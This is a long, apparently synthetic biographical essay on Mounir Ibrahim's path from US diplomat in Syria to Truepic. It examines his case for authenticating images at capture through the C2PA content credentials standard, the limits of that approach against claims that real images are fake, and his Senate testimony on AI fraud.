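# Mounir Ibrahim: From US Diplomat to Public Affairs at Truepic

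## The Foreign Service years, Syria and the move to Truepic

Mounir Ibrahim was a career diplomat in the US Foreign Service from 2009 to 2017, with postings at the embassy in Damascus as the Syrian uprising began and later at the US Mission to the United Nations in New York. In October 2026 Ibrahim was chief communications officer and head of public affairs at Truepic, a company that authenticates photographs and videos.

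Ibrahim attributes the career change to working on Syria. In *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, written testimony for a US Senate subcommittee, Ibrahim (2024) recalled that diplomatic work, including the time in Damascus, had made clear "the urgency of verifying the authenticity of digital content" when senior officials make decisions about security. The testimony does not identify a particular image or decision. Truepic had a use for a diplomat because in 2018 it was looking for humanitarian partners as well as commercial customers.

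Truepic works on content provenance, a record of where a photo, video or sound file came from and what changes it has gone through. The main alternative is detection, examining a finished file for signs that someone faked or altered it. Truepic sits on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which dates from 2021 and maintains an open technical standard also called C2PA. The standard defines Content Credentials, signed provenance records that a viewer can open and read. The digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved the data. The record also relies on a hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file changes, so later tampering can be detected. Truepic specialises in authentication at capture, signing an image and its details at the moment the camera takes it.

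The liar's dividend is the advantage a wrongdoer gains when people know that fakes exist, which makes real evidence easy to dismiss as fake. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ibrahim (2023) took the phrase from the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. The term fits Syria better than the others do.

### Degrees and postings

Most published information about Ibrahim's education and early career comes from a one-paragraph biography. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Mounir Ibrahim* page includes it, and pages of the same name at the Wilson Center, Tech Policy Press and MIT Technology Review have slightly different versions. All four presumably got the text from Ibrahim or Truepic, so their agreement does little to confirm it.

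By this account, Ibrahim earned a bachelor's degree in international relations and political science at American University and a master's in international affairs at Columbia University, and served in the Foreign Service from 2009 to 2017. The Columbia degree is somewhat better supported, because *Mounir Ibrahim*, a page from Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs, lists it separately from the biography.

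The same paragraph lists five postings: Damascus, Washington, Istanbul, Bogotá and New York. Only two have dates. Ibrahim wrote the essay *Syria* with Robert Ford, who had been the US ambassador there, for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank (Ford and Ibrahim, 2021). According to its author's note, Ibrahim was in Syria from 2010 to 2011 and at the UN mission from 2015 to 2017. If the list is chronological, he served in Washington, Istanbul and Bogotá between 2011 and 2015, but no source confirms that.

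Two other records date from those undated years. According to TechCamp, a State Department training programme, the publication Diplomatic Courier put Ibrahim on its 2013 list of "Top 99 Under 33" foreign policy leaders. Baltimore Magazine's *Coming Home*, a 2014 profile of Ford, describes Ibrahim as a Foreign Service officer who had worked closely with the ambassador in Syria. This description is useful because it is a journalist's account from the time and is independent of the later supplied text.

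A speaker's biography also calls Ibrahim a "key Syria adviser" to various ambassadors and "Presidential Cabinet Members". The Middle East Institute's *Mounir Ibrahim* page mentions only "several ambassadors", while Truepic's 2018 announcement of his hiring lists ambassadors and permanent representatives to the United Nations. The cabinet members and the permanent representatives may well be the same people, since Samantha Power and Nikki Haley, who held the UN post in those years, both had cabinet rank. None of these profiles names the officials or describes any advice Ibrahim gave them, so it is unknown how much his views influenced American policy on Syria.

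### The Damascus embassy in 2011

Ibrahim was already posted to Syria when Ford arrived in January 2011 as the first US ambassador there in more than five years. The uprising started two months later. Ford and Ibrahim recalled hearing of the first demonstration as "a quiet whisper" among diplomats. Some youngsters had run through the Hamadiya market shouting for freedom while the rest of the capital watched the Arab Spring in nearby countries on television. Over the next few days the two diplomats saw well-known activists, many of them friends, beaten and arrested at a silent protest for prisoners of conscience. By the following week there were protests throughout the country.

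The essay uses "we" throughout, so readers can't tell which memories are Ibrahim's alone. Most of it is an argument about the last UN aid crossing into Idlib province, which Russia wanted to close. It mentions the widely seen photograph of Alan Kurdi, the drowned Syrian child, but doesn't discuss how to verify that such a photograph is real.

The best-known episode of that year was Ambassador Ford's trip to Hama in July. He drove 217 kilometres to the city of almost a million people, where huge crowds were demonstrating against the government of President Bashar al-Assad and the army was rumoured to be about to move in. Ford told Baltimore Magazine that he wanted someone there to see what happened. If the government claimed that the protesters had started the violence, "maybe they did, maybe they didn't", but the embassy could report what its own people had seen. Ford travelled with a defence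 attaché, an operations officer and a bodyguard, and the French ambassador came in another vehicle, but no source mentions Ibrahim being on the trip.

Demonstrators recognised the car and covered it with flowers and olive branches, and video of the scene appeared on YouTube. Syrian official media accused Ford of inciting violence. In The Washington Diplomat's *Ford Doesn't Mince Words About U.S. Failures in Syria* (2014), Ford responded that the Americans had defended the right to protest peacefully, had never endorsed the opposition's demands, and had told the government they were coming.

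A few days after the visit, Assad's supporters attacked the embassy. The Washington Diplomat reported that over three days that July they threw rocks, eggs and paint, smashed reinforced windows and security cameras, set fire to the roof and then went on to Ford's residence. Others attacked the French embassy at the same time. At one point only an iron door separated the crowd from the staff, and Marines stood inside with loaded rifles. The door held, and the Syrian police took three hours to arrive and disperse the crowd. On 29 September a mob assaulted Ford and the embassy's chief political officer at a meeting with an opposition figure in Damascus, and in October Washington recalled Ford because of threats to his safety. The details of the siege come largely from Ford's recollections three years later. It is unclear from these accounts whether Ibrahim was in the building that day.

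Ibrahim told Baltimore Magazine in 2014 that some ambassadors work at appeasing whoever they think they need to in Washington and keep polishing their reports, whereas Ford "has always been about making the human connection", which Ibrahim saw as the essence of the job. In these comments, Ibrahim praised Ford for going out and meeting people but didn't mention photographs or verification, subjects that Ibrahim would later trace back to Damascus.

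### Why disputed images mattered to diplomats

Bennett and Sagalyn note in *Former U.S. ambassador to Syria outlines challenges to rebuilding the war-torn country* that the United States shut its Damascus embassy in 2012. American diplomats did not return until after Assad's fall, so they could not repeat the drive to Hama. They probably had to rely more on pictures and video taken by Syrians in place of the eyewitness Ford had wanted, which probably gave the Syrian government a strong motive to call those images fake.

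In 2016, an interviewer from Swiss media showed Assad a photograph of Omran Daqneesh, a five-year-old covered in blood and dust after a rescue in Aleppo, where local medical workers said an airstrike had destroyed his family's home. "This is a forged picture and not a real one," Assad replied, and the interviewer moved on. TIME had by then spoken to the photographer, a videographer, a surgeon and a nurse, who had all met the boy on the night of the rescue. Their accounts agree with one another and contradict Assad's. Omran's ten-year-old brother died of wounds from the same attack a few days later. In an interview released a day before Assad's, his wife, Asma, spoke of Omran as a real child among many who had suffered.

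Nothing connects Ibrahim with this photograph, but it shows how much more work it can take to rebut a denial than to make one. Rebutting a one-sentence denial that offered no evidence took interviews with four witnesses to a night in a besieged city.

A second case reached the Security Council. The council met on 5 April 2017 over a chemical attack in Syria, and Haley said that Russia could not escape responsibility, in a speech that Fortune's *Nikki Haley Rips Into Russia for Defending Syria's Use of Chemical Weapons* (2017) quotes at length. A week later Syria's ambassador answered with claims from Swedish Professors and Doctors for Human Rights, a group that had released a video supposedly showing actors staging the aftermath of a gas attack. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, the footage showed volunteers from the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, responding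 to a chemical attack in 2015, and the group had not mentioned that it was two years old. By that account, the footage was real but the claims about it were false. A trustworthy record of when and where it was filmed would have exposed the wrong date at once, though it would not by itself have proved that the people on screen weren't acting.

Ibrahim's posting to the UN mission ended in 2017. The sources don't include the month, so it is unclear whether he was still there in April.

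By the following spring, when Ibrahim had already left the Foreign Service, such images were part of the public case for military action. After the attack on Douma on 7 April 2018, Prime Minister Theresa May and the White House both cited pictures from the scene when they justified strikes on Syria. Amnesty International's *How open source evidence took a lead role in the response* (2018) pointed out that people had documented earlier chemical attacks in the same way, but that governments had rarely relied on such material so heavily in their public statements. When a government uses a video to help justify military action, diplomats need to know whether the video is real.

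### Truepic

Truepic began as a response to misleading photos online, not to Syria or war. Its founder, Craig Stack, told the business site Xconomy for *Fake Photo Blocker* that the idea came from dating profiles with decades-old pictures, fake photographs of Super Bowl tickets on Craigslist and misleading pictures of homes on Airbnb. Hoax images from the 2016 presidential campaign were another motivation. Stack saw insurance as an especially good market because fraudulent property and casualty claims came to roughly $34 billion.

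Truepic released its first app in 2017. As soon as a user took a picture, the app sent it to a Truepic server, which saved the image and its metadata (details such as the time) and assigned a six-digit code. The exported picture showed the code and a web address, so anyone who doubted the picture could look up the original and compare. The app was free for consumers, and businesses paid a subscription. The company's 2018 announcement and the Xconomy article both point to 2016 as its founding year, but Ibrahim told the Senate in 2023 that Truepic had worked on the problem since 2015.

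The first record of Ibrahim at Truepic is from 21 June 2018, when Truepic (2018) announced $8 million in new funding and listed Ibrahim among its recent hires, as vice president of strategic initiatives. Ibrahim therefore joined between leaving government in 2017 and the middle of 2018. Truepic then had 16 full-time employees. Ibrahim's job was to apply the technology to "global humanitarian and social challenges" through partnerships. The announcement described a wide range of customers. Reddit moderators used Truepic to check the identity of people who took questions from the public, a cosmetics company used it for before-and-after photographs, and the Antiquities Coalition used it to record threatened heritage sites in Nubia.

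The Syrian American Medical Society stands out among the customers because of Ibrahim's past. It was using the app to document conditions inside Syria, and its president, Ahmed Tarakji, complained in the announcement that for seven years "negative actors" had used the possibility of manipulated images as an excuse to undermine genuine documentation. Tarakji, whose staff were taking the pictures, was describing the liar's dividend without using the term. The announcement contains no mention of Ibrahim bringing the society in, and the society may have signed up before he arrived.

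Alongside its capture technology, Truepic was developing ways to detect deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered media that show something that did not happen. In December 2018 it bought Fourandsix Technologies, a detection company founded by the image-forensics expert Hany Farid. According to Axios' *Truepic acquires rival startup to combat deepfakes*, Fourandsix's tool relied on the fact that each model of phone or camera compresses pictures in its own way, so a file with the wrong compression pattern had probably passed through an editing program. Truepic needed this tool for the enormous number of pictures that people took without its app. Its chief executive, Jeff McGregor, said that getting the company's own technology into phones' built-in cameras and onto social media would probably take ten years, so Truepic was starting with industries that would pay.

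By early 2019 Ibrahim had worked with State Department people again, as a trainer at a TechCamp workshop on disinformation in Cyprus. Sticha (2019), in *Together Against Disinformation*, reports that Ibrahim taught participants about blockchain and photo-verification tools, and quotes the hope "that ultimately people will be the solution". The supplied biography adds that the Wall Street Journal has featured Ibrahim's writing, but gives no date or subject.

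Ibrahim's title has changed several times since. It went from vice president of strategic initiatives to vice president of public affairs and impact, though only undated profiles record that change. The November 2023 Senate statement gives the title as "Executive Vice President", and the November 2024 testimony gives the present one, chief communications officer and head of public affairs. Truepic's *About us* page, which also shows an award the company announced on 20 October 2026, still lists Ibrahim under that title. Many event pages give one of the older titles.

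Ibrahim has also taught at Columbia. Ibrahim's title is "adjunct professor" in the supplied biography and "Lecturer of International and Public Affairs (Part-time)" on Columbia SIPA's page. That page lists no course or start date, and it still shows Ibrahim's first Truepic title, so it doesn't establish that Ibrahim still teaches there.

Truepic's business in 2026 looks much more like Stack's original plan than like Ibrahim's experience in Syria. The announcements in its *Newsroom* from February to October of that year concern insurance claims, home and construction loans, and warranties. One covers a partnership with the phone-case maker OtterBox, in which Truepic authenticated images for more than 100,000 warranty claims in four months.

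## Ibrahim's case for authenticating images when they are taken

Truepic's technology works the same way for a picture of a cracked phone as for one of a bombed hospital, and Ibrahim's argument for it applies almost as broadly. He argues that people make serious decisions based on pictures, but fakes can mislead them, and the guilty can dismiss real pictures as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Because detection is too slow and unreliable to settle these disputes at scale, he thinks cameras should sign pictures when they take them.

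### The trouble with checking afterwards

Ibrahim's case draws partly on personal experience. In an interview for Digital Trends' *How a blockchain-based digital photo notary is fighting fraud and fake news*, Ibrahim described a growing stream of pictures of atrocities, which other members of the UN Security Council undermined because nobody could prove the pictures were authentic. "It was a way to shrug off responsibility," Ibrahim said. The interview doesn't name the countries or the pictures. Schonauer (2018) linked to it in *State of the Art* on 13 February 2018, four months before Truepic announced the hire, which helps date Ibrahim's move to the company.

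People can verify such pictures by hand, but it takes time. *Why Proof?* (2017), by WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people film abuses, describes how the Syrian Archive does it. Its staff match buildings, trees and minarets against satellite images and other photographs, and they study regional accents. In *Would today’s George Holliday, the documenter of the beating of Rodney King* (2014), WITNESS had already counted more than half a million videos from Syria that might document abuses. Checking them at an hour each would take one person about 250 years of full-time work.

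Software is faster, but it makes mistakes and people can fool it. McGregor, Truepic's chief executive, said in 2021 that detecting manipulation after capture was "not a viable path forward" because it would not scale, according to Tech Brew's *Anti-deepfake company Truepic authenticates images, rather than detecting fakes*. McGregor's company was selling the alternative, and had bought a detection company less than three years earlier.

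A Microsoft study, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, provides better evidence. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) guess that good proprietary detectors are about 95% accurate when they know the image generator and nobody is trying to fool them. Off-the-shelf detectors do much worse, and some detectors have caught fewer than 30% of deepfakes when deliberately attacked. Even at 95% accuracy, a detector checking the roughly 350 million photos that people uploaded to Facebook each day in 2014 would make about 17.5 million mistakes a day.

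Even a detector that works perfectly can help a liar. Someone can feed a real photograph into an AI generator to get a near-copy, then discredit the original by publishing the detector's correct finding that the copy is synthetic. Young and colleagues conclude that a digital signature on the original is "the only trustable protection" against claims that a real image is fake. Microsoft has a stake in that conclusion because it co-founded C2PA and its venture fund led a Truepic funding round, though the same study openly describes the weaknesses of credentials.

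### Blockchain and Assad, 2018

Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, recalled arguing in a March 2018 Wall Street Journal article that emerging technology for authenticating images "could help hold war criminals like Bashar al-Assad" accountable. This account of the article relies on that summary and the article's web address, which reads "use blockchain to hold Assad accountable". Neither explains how a court or the Security Council would use authenticated images to punish Assad.

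A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which makes it very hard to alter an old entry unnoticed. McGregor told Digital Trends that a picture took roughly 12 seconds to go from the shutter button to Truepic's server, receive the server's time stamp, pass a set of computer-vision tests and have its hash sent to the Bitcoin blockchain. Truepic also compared the phone's reported location with nearby Wi-Fi signals and barometric pressure. Anyone could later check the picture against the Bitcoin entry without trusting Truepic not to alter its files.

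Speed mattered because denials come quickly. In ASU News' *Fighting fake photos, one social stream at a time* (2018), Braden Allenby of Arizona State University's Weaponized Narrative Initiative said that events such as hospital bombings or chemical attacks immediately set off a surge of disinformation, mostly from Russian sources. A Bitcoin entry made within seconds of taking a picture would show that the picture existed before the argument over it began. Holding Assad accountable would also have required evidence of who dropped the bomb, which the entry could not provide.

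### Earlier work by WITNESS and the Guardian Project

The idea predated 2018. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), Sam Gregory of WITNESS writes that WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group of mobile security specialists, started building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years earlier. They were reacting partly to many claims that real footage from places like Syria was false. Ibrahim encountered the same problem at the UN.

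Their first tool was InformaCam. *Introducing InformaCam*, by the Guardian Project developer harlo (2012), presented it as a way to produce images that courts could use, with the International Bar Association as a partner. The app collected the phone's position, compass bearing and light readings, along with the identities of nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi networks, and signed a record of each capture and edit with the user's private key. It then saved two versions, a full one encrypted for a trusted recipient and a stripped one for the public. The stripped version was meant to keep people safe, since the data that helps the BBC confirm who filmed a video, and in which Syrian town, can also expose that person (Poynter, 2013).

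InformaCam also computed a hash of the pixels. Another developer, n8fr8 (2014), suggested in *Four Ways InformaCam Powers Mobile Media Verification* that the hash be sent immediately to a third party by text message or Twitter, as a kind of public notary. Truepic later used Bitcoin for this. Nieman Lab reported that the Knight Foundation gave InformaCam $320,000.

WITNESS soon doubted that a specialist app would be enough. George Holliday, who filmed police beating Rodney King in 1991, was a bystander, and WITNESS expected that the next bystander like him would not have a human rights app. In a dangerous place, having one could mark the owner as an activist. So in 2014 WITNESS called for an optional "proof" mode in ordinary cameras and platforms, and named insurance as a commercial use for it. The two groups went on to build ProofMode, an Android app that signs images and the details of their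 capture. Gregory says they also talked to Apple in about 2016 or 2017 but were too early. Apple announced its own signing mode in September 2026.

### An open standard, 2023

By late 2023, Ibrahim's argument no longer included blockchain. In *Written Statement by Mounir Ibrahim* (2023), prepared for the Senate's AI forum, he emphasized interoperability, the ability of every device and platform to read the same record and add to it. A picture may pass through several programs and websites in a day, and a record that only Truepic's server can interpret is little use on most of them. Content Credentials travel with the file and, as C2PA explains, don't depend on a blockchain. Ibrahim wanted signing to be an option in the phone's camera, next to portrait mode, and opposed making it the default. WITNESS had asked for something similar nine years earlier.

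Suppose a resident of a shelled town photographs a damaged apartment block with a phone that supports the standard. The phone records that it created the image, the time, and the location if the resident has chosen to include it. It then computes a hash from the image data. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is a string of 256 ones and zeros. There are about 10^77 possible strings, so the chance that a different picture would produce the same one is negligible.

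Next the phone bundles the statements and the hash and signs the bundle with its secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key can't produce new signatures. A certificate connects the public key to a signer, and C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts to issue these certificates. Web browsers identify websites in much the same way.

The phone can also request a time stamp from an outside service to confirm that the file existed at that moment. If the shelling has cut off the internet, C2PA (2025) allows the phone to add the stamp later, as long as the certificate hasn't expired. A later stamp shows only that the picture existed by the time the phone reconnected, so a viewer has to trust the phone's clock for the hour of the shelling.

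A human rights group receives the photograph and brightens it in an editing program that supports the standard. The program checks the original record, notes the result, lists the first picture as the "parent" of the new one, and adds the edit. It then computes a new hash and signs with its own key. When a journalist opens the picture, the viewing software recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the signature and the signer's certificate. The journalist can read the records of both the capture and the edit. But the file usually doesn't include the original pixels, so the journalist has to trust the editing program's check of the first record.

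Suppose somebody opens the finished picture in a program that ignores the standard and darkens one pixel of the wall, from a brightness of 118 to 117. No viewer would notice, but the hash would be completely different and no longer match the record. Writing the new hash into the record would break the signature, and they don't have the key to make another. The journalist's software would report a mismatch, but this wouldn't show whether the change matters, because an ordinary resize would cause a mismatch just as painting in a missile would.

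A forger can still delete the record and circulate the picture unsigned, or open the altered picture in a program that supports the standard and get a new signature. C2PA says the new signer then implicitly vouches for the unrecorded change, and viewers have to decide whether they trust that signer.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Even a perfect record for the apartment block wouldn't show who shelled the building or whether someone had placed a child's toy in the rubble for effect. C2PA says that provenance alone cannot show whether content is true. Ibrahim agreed in 2023, calling credentials "not instant indicators of truth or falsehood" and comparing them to nutrition labels.

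A camera can also sign a real photograph of a fake one. McGregor told Digital Trends that Truepic saw early on that a fraudster could find a picture of a wrecked car online, photograph it and send the new image to an insurer with genuine details of time and place. Truepic responded with tests of whether the camera was facing a flat surface or a real scene. Those tests are a form of detection, so authentication at capture still relies partly on the detection it was supposed to avoid.

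On 7 September 2018 Muhammad Najem, a 16-year-old in Idlib, Syria, tweeted a 57-second video, filmed with Truepic's app, asking President Trump for international observers. It got more than 120,000 views after Al Jazeera English shared it, and anyone could open a page with green ticks marking the checks it had passed. According to BREAKER's *Deepfakes Are Becoming Scarily Realistic. Cue Blockchain* (2019), commenters still questioned what Najem was saying. The app could support the claim that the video came from that place and time, but it could not show whether Assad's forces were about to attack.

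This limits how well Ibrahim's proposal counters the liar's dividend. When Assad called the photograph of Omran Daqneesh forged, a valid signature would have directly rebutted the claim. But a signature does little against the Syrian ambassador's suggestion that actors had staged a gas attack. If signed pictures become common, I expect fewer accusations of forgery and more of staging.

### The argument over watermarks

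A watermark is a signal hidden in the image or sound itself, which a matching decoder can read. In 2023, Ibrahim objected to relying on watermarks alone. If a company keeps its decoder private, the watermark may work well on that company's platform, but other platforms can't read it when the picture is shared there. If the company publishes the decoder, bad actors can use it to add or remove the mark. A false "AI-made" mark on a real photograph would then add to the liar's dividend.

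Ibrahim acknowledged in the same statement that most social media platforms strip credentials from the files people post. A watermark can survive because it is part of the picture. Digimarc's *Protecting Truth and Democracy in the Age of AI, Deepfakes, and Misinformation* (2024) announced that version 2.1 of the C2PA standard combined credentials with watermarks. Digimarc sells watermarks and co-chairs C2PA's task force on them.

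The watermark in this arrangement needs to carry only an identifier. If a platform strips the record from the photograph of the apartment block, a viewer's software can read the identifier and use it to retrieve the record from an online store. If there is no watermark, the software can search with a fingerprint, a code computed from the picture's general appearance, but C2PA recommends that a person review those matches. A public list of watermarking methods and a common way to query the stores partly address Ibrahim's complaint that outsiders can't read a closed system. In September 2025, C2PA members were still discussing how software should find the right store without a central directory.

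The complaint about public decoders is still valid. Young and colleagues warn that attackers can reverse-engineer a watermark by repeatedly testing images on its decoder, and they cite research that removed watermarks almost perfectly. Pairing does help against forgery, because if someone copies the building's watermark onto a fake, the identifier leads to a record whose hash doesn't match the fake.

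The same check can also fail for legitimate copies. Young and colleagues have high confidence in a recovered record only if its hash matches the picture being checked, and social media platforms often resize pictures as well as stripping their records. Someone viewing a resized copy can recover the original's history but can't be certain that the copy is faithful to the original. A fact-checker would find that history useful, but someone scrolling past the picture on a phone probably wouldn't get much from it.

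### Images for machines, 2026

In October 2026 Ibrahim extended the argument to decisions made with AI. Ibrahim wrote that AI systems now make or strongly influence decisions "ranging from drone strikes in a war zone to insurance claims", and that many of these depend on pictures. Ibrahim cited a Gartner survey in which 27% of organisations expected AI to make decisions mainly without human intervention by 2028, and a survey of insurers about altered images. A system that approves thousands of claims based on false pictures would spread fraud faster than any human adjuster could. Ibrahim therefore wants an AI system's verifiable connection to reality to be "a basic condition of its deployment".

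Ibrahim is sceptical that a capable AI will learn to spot fakes on its own, because fraudsters can choose image generators that leave no identifying marks and can use free tools to remove a model's safeguards. A stronger reason to authenticate images when they are taken is the problem of "cheapfakes", simple deceptions that need no AI, such as giving a real photograph a false date or location. Because the pixels are genuine, even a very capable system may find no sign of the deception in them, but it could check the claimed date and location against a signed record made when the photograph was taken.

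Ibrahim's two examples are less alike than the article suggests. An insurer can require a customer to photograph a dented car with a particular app, and Truepic's business depends on companies doing so, but an army can't require that of a stranger who films a convoy. When an army uses pictures from its own drones, misreading a genuine image may well be a bigger danger than forgery.

The proposal is also in tension with Ibrahim's view in 2023 that people should be free to choose whether to sign their pictures, because that choice means less if the system deciding a claim accepts only signed ones. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust media without credentials, and adds that the standard is not meant to create a two-tier system. Almost every Syrian with a phone was taking unsigned pictures in 2011, and Ibrahim's article doesn't explain what an AI system should do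 with such pictures.

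## Work in standards bodies, in the Senate and in Ukraine

Ibrahim's plan depends on a shared standard, which no single company can create. Truepic has pursued this mainly through C2PA, and Ibrahim has promoted the standard to Congress and foreign governments.

### Truepic's seat at C2PA

Truepic has been a member of C2PA since its launch, which C2PA's *News* page dates to 22 February 2021. The page lists six founders: Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic. C2PA is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit that provides standards groups with a legal structure and ready-made contracts. Under the membership agreement online in July 2025, steering members govern the project, coordinate its working groups and manage its assets. General members can join any working group but do not sit on the steering committee. Contributors can join only the working groups that the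 committee opens to them.

Each steering member picks its own representative, and the committee tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a proposal needs the votes of three-quarters of the steering members that have attended at least half of the last four meetings. Each company has one vote no matter how many people it sends, so Truepic's vote counts as much as Google's. With six founders, a proposal needed five votes, so Truepic could block it with one ally. With eleven active members, a proposal needs nine votes, so Truepic would need two allies to block it.

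C2PA's *Membership* page still listed Truepic on the committee in November 2026, alongside Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and TikTok. Two founders, Arm and Intel, have left the committee. Arm is now a general member and Intel is a contributor. Intel was still on the committee in September 2024, when C2PA (2024) announced Meta's arrival. Truepic is the only company on the committee whose main business is authenticating images, so it probably has the most to gain, relative to its size, if the standard spreads.

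The seat belongs to Truepic, and C2PA's pages on its membership and governance don't list a personal office for Ibrahim or identify the company's representative. Andrew Jenks of Microsoft was the first chair, and Clement Wolf was chair in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). Ibrahim has helped with outreach, though. In 2024 Ibrahim told senators that "we" had spent a lot of time that year raising awareness of the standard abroad, including through an event at the French embassy in Washington.

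### The Content Authenticity Initiative and the Partnership on AI

C2PA is easy to confuse with the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe runs. Andy Parsons, who heads the initiative, explained the difference at *We Hold These Truths*, a 2023 event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. C2PA is a small group that writes the technical standard. Parsons said that attending all of its meetings could take 15 hours a week, as it did for some people from Adobe, Microsoft and Truepic. The initiative's members endorse the idea of provenance and use free software that Parsons's team builds on the standard. The initiative had about 1,000 members at the time and has since passed 5,000, so membership is weak evidence of a company's influence.

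The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members come from industry, universities, civil society and the media. In February 2023 it launched a framework of recommended practices for people who build, create or distribute AI-made media. Truepic (2023) announced in September that it had joined the framework, and in the same post called itself a founding member of C2PA and the Content Authenticity Initiative.

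Supporters of the framework submit case studies, and Truepic wrote one about its work in Ukraine. Partnership on AI (2024) released it with four others on 19 November, the day of Ibrahim's Senate hearing, and quoted Ibrahim praising the organisation. He was speaking for Truepic, and no source shows him holding an office in either organisation. The Partnership used the case studies to recommend standard labels and better-funded public education, and Ibrahim asked the Senate for education funding that afternoon.

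### OpenAI's certificates and Qualcomm's chip

Truepic started out helping people prove that their photographs were real, but it also helps other companies identify AI-made images. Images from ChatGPT carry signed Content Credentials, and according to Ibrahim's 2024 testimony, Truepic provides the certificate authority that vouches for the signer. LinkedIn, Instagram or Facebook can then recognise the certificate and tell users that the image is AI-made.

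Truepic had already done some work of this kind. In 2023 Ibrahim described a deepfake video that the company had made with the studio Revel.ai and the AI commentator Nina Schick. The video openly carried credentials. Truepic had also worked with Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to offer credentials to users of open models.

The arrangement with the chip maker Qualcomm is closer to Ibrahim's original aim. In October 2023 the two companies announced that phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip could sign both camera pictures and AI images made on the phone. The phones sign them in a "trusted execution environment", an isolated part of the processor, which makes it harder for a malicious app to steal the key or tamper with the record. In his statement to the Senate that November, Ibrahim gave an estimate that smartphones take 90% of all digital photos, which explains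 why Truepic wanted its technology inside the phone.

But a phone maker still has to build the feature into its camera, and Ibrahim was speaking to senators about "future smart phones" a year after the announcement.

### The AI Insight Forum, November 2023

Ibrahim's first Senate appearance was at a forum on transparency and copyright on 29 November 2023, organised by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young. In his written statement, Ibrahim argued for a shared standard and described two obstacles. Too few companies had adopted C2PA, and the public didn't know what Content Credentials meant. He thought the second problem was perhaps the larger one.

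Ibrahim therefore wanted the government to attach Content Credentials to its own communications, so that people would get used to seeing them. He also suggested in the statement that the National Science Foundation and the departments of Commerce, Education and State could fund research on how best to display and explain credentials, and that teachers could use the findings in their courses. He pointed to early studies from Oxford and the University of Washington as a start. He didn't ask Congress in the statement to make credentials compulsory, and he didn't say how much the research should cost.

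Signing official announcements is the easiest of these requests to defend. An agency can do it on its own, and it would help people spot forged announcements, though only once they expected real ones to be signed.

The forums led to a bipartisan roadmap on AI. Ibrahim cited it a year later when asking another group of senators to consider provenance for both real and synthetic media.

### The consumer protection hearing, November 2024

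Ibrahim was one of four witnesses before the Senate subcommittee on consumer protection on 19 November 2024. The others were Hany Farid, Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, and Dorota Mani. Classmates of Mani's 14-year-old daughter had used AI to make sexual images of the daughter and other girls.

Ibrahim mentioned Damascus only briefly this time and concentrated on people who have few ways to defend themselves. In the written testimony, Ibrahim described deepfakes of school leaders making racist remarks in New York and Maryland, and people on the forum 4chan sharing tools to make deepfakes of judges and defendants at parole hearings in Louisiana. Ibrahim also repeated a report that deepfake phishing had grown by 3,000% in a year. The testimony cites an article on the technology site HackerNoon for that figure, and such a large percentage may just reflect a very small number of initial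 cases.

Farid endorsed provenance most strongly, telling the senators that signing content at creation was the only technique that could work on billions of uploads a day. He said detection could succeed given enough time, but that the half-life of a social media post was 30 to 60 seconds. His opinion carries weight because his own field is detection, though he has a tie to Truepic, which bought his company in 2018. He also warned that attackers would defeat credentials and watermarks.

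Senator Ben Ray Luján pointed out that more than 43 million Americans speak Spanish at home and asked whether C2PA's standards covered how to display a file's origin in Spanish. Ibrahim replied that the icon would look much the same in any language, but that C2PA still wanted to work on translating the information about the standard.

When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked about international cooperation, Ibrahim suggested that the G7 and G20 agree on best practices, and said the EU's AI Act might go too far for Americans. He also suggested that social media companies could design their algorithms to show people transparent content "without suppressing anything else". That is hard to do because a feed has limited places near the top, so moving signed pictures up pushes unsigned ones down.

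The chairman, John Hickenlooper, asked what would encourage more companies to adopt labelling standards. Ibrahim said that insurers and other businesses were adopting provenance because AI fakes threatened their operations, while dating sites, home-rental sites and online marketplaces had seen neither financial rewards for protecting their users nor consequences for failing to. By his account, market incentives were helping to protect Truepic's business customers but not the consumers the hearing was about.

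Ibrahim stopped short of arguing for regulation. Luján asked in writing whether social media companies should be free to choose whether to display credentials. Ibrahim called it "essential" that they pass the information on and said they should always disclose whether a picture came from a camera or from AI, but he didn't say whether the law should require this. Brookman, asked almost the same question, said Consumer Reports supports mandates. Ibrahim did tell Luján at the hearing that signing should remain optional for photographers.

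As in 2023, Ibrahim used the testimony to ask Congress to fund education and research and to hold more hearings. In a written answer to Senator Maria Cantwell, Ibrahim added requests for public awareness campaigns run through industry groups, forums where companies in one sector could compare their defences, and grants or tax incentives for firms that invest in preventing fraud. Ibrahim also wanted Congress to set aside money for agencies such as the Small Business Administration and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to adopt the same technology.

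Truepic sells that technology, and an insurance customer was already using it after natural disasters. The proposal may still be good, because disaster aid agencies, like insurers, have to judge pictures of damage. But Congress would need evidence from someone other than a vendor that the savings exceed the cost.

It is hard to find any legislation that came from Ibrahim's requests. The Take It Down Act, which Mani urged the senators to pass, became law in May 2025, but it covers the publication and removal of intimate images, not provenance. BABL AI's *U.S. Senators Push for AI Legislation to Tackle Fraud and Scams* reported that another bill discussed at the hearing, on outside audits of AI systems, was still in committee as of September 2025. It also reported that agencies were doing more than Congress to advance provenance standards. The report is a weak source because it described the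 Take It Down Act as still moving through Congress months after it became law.

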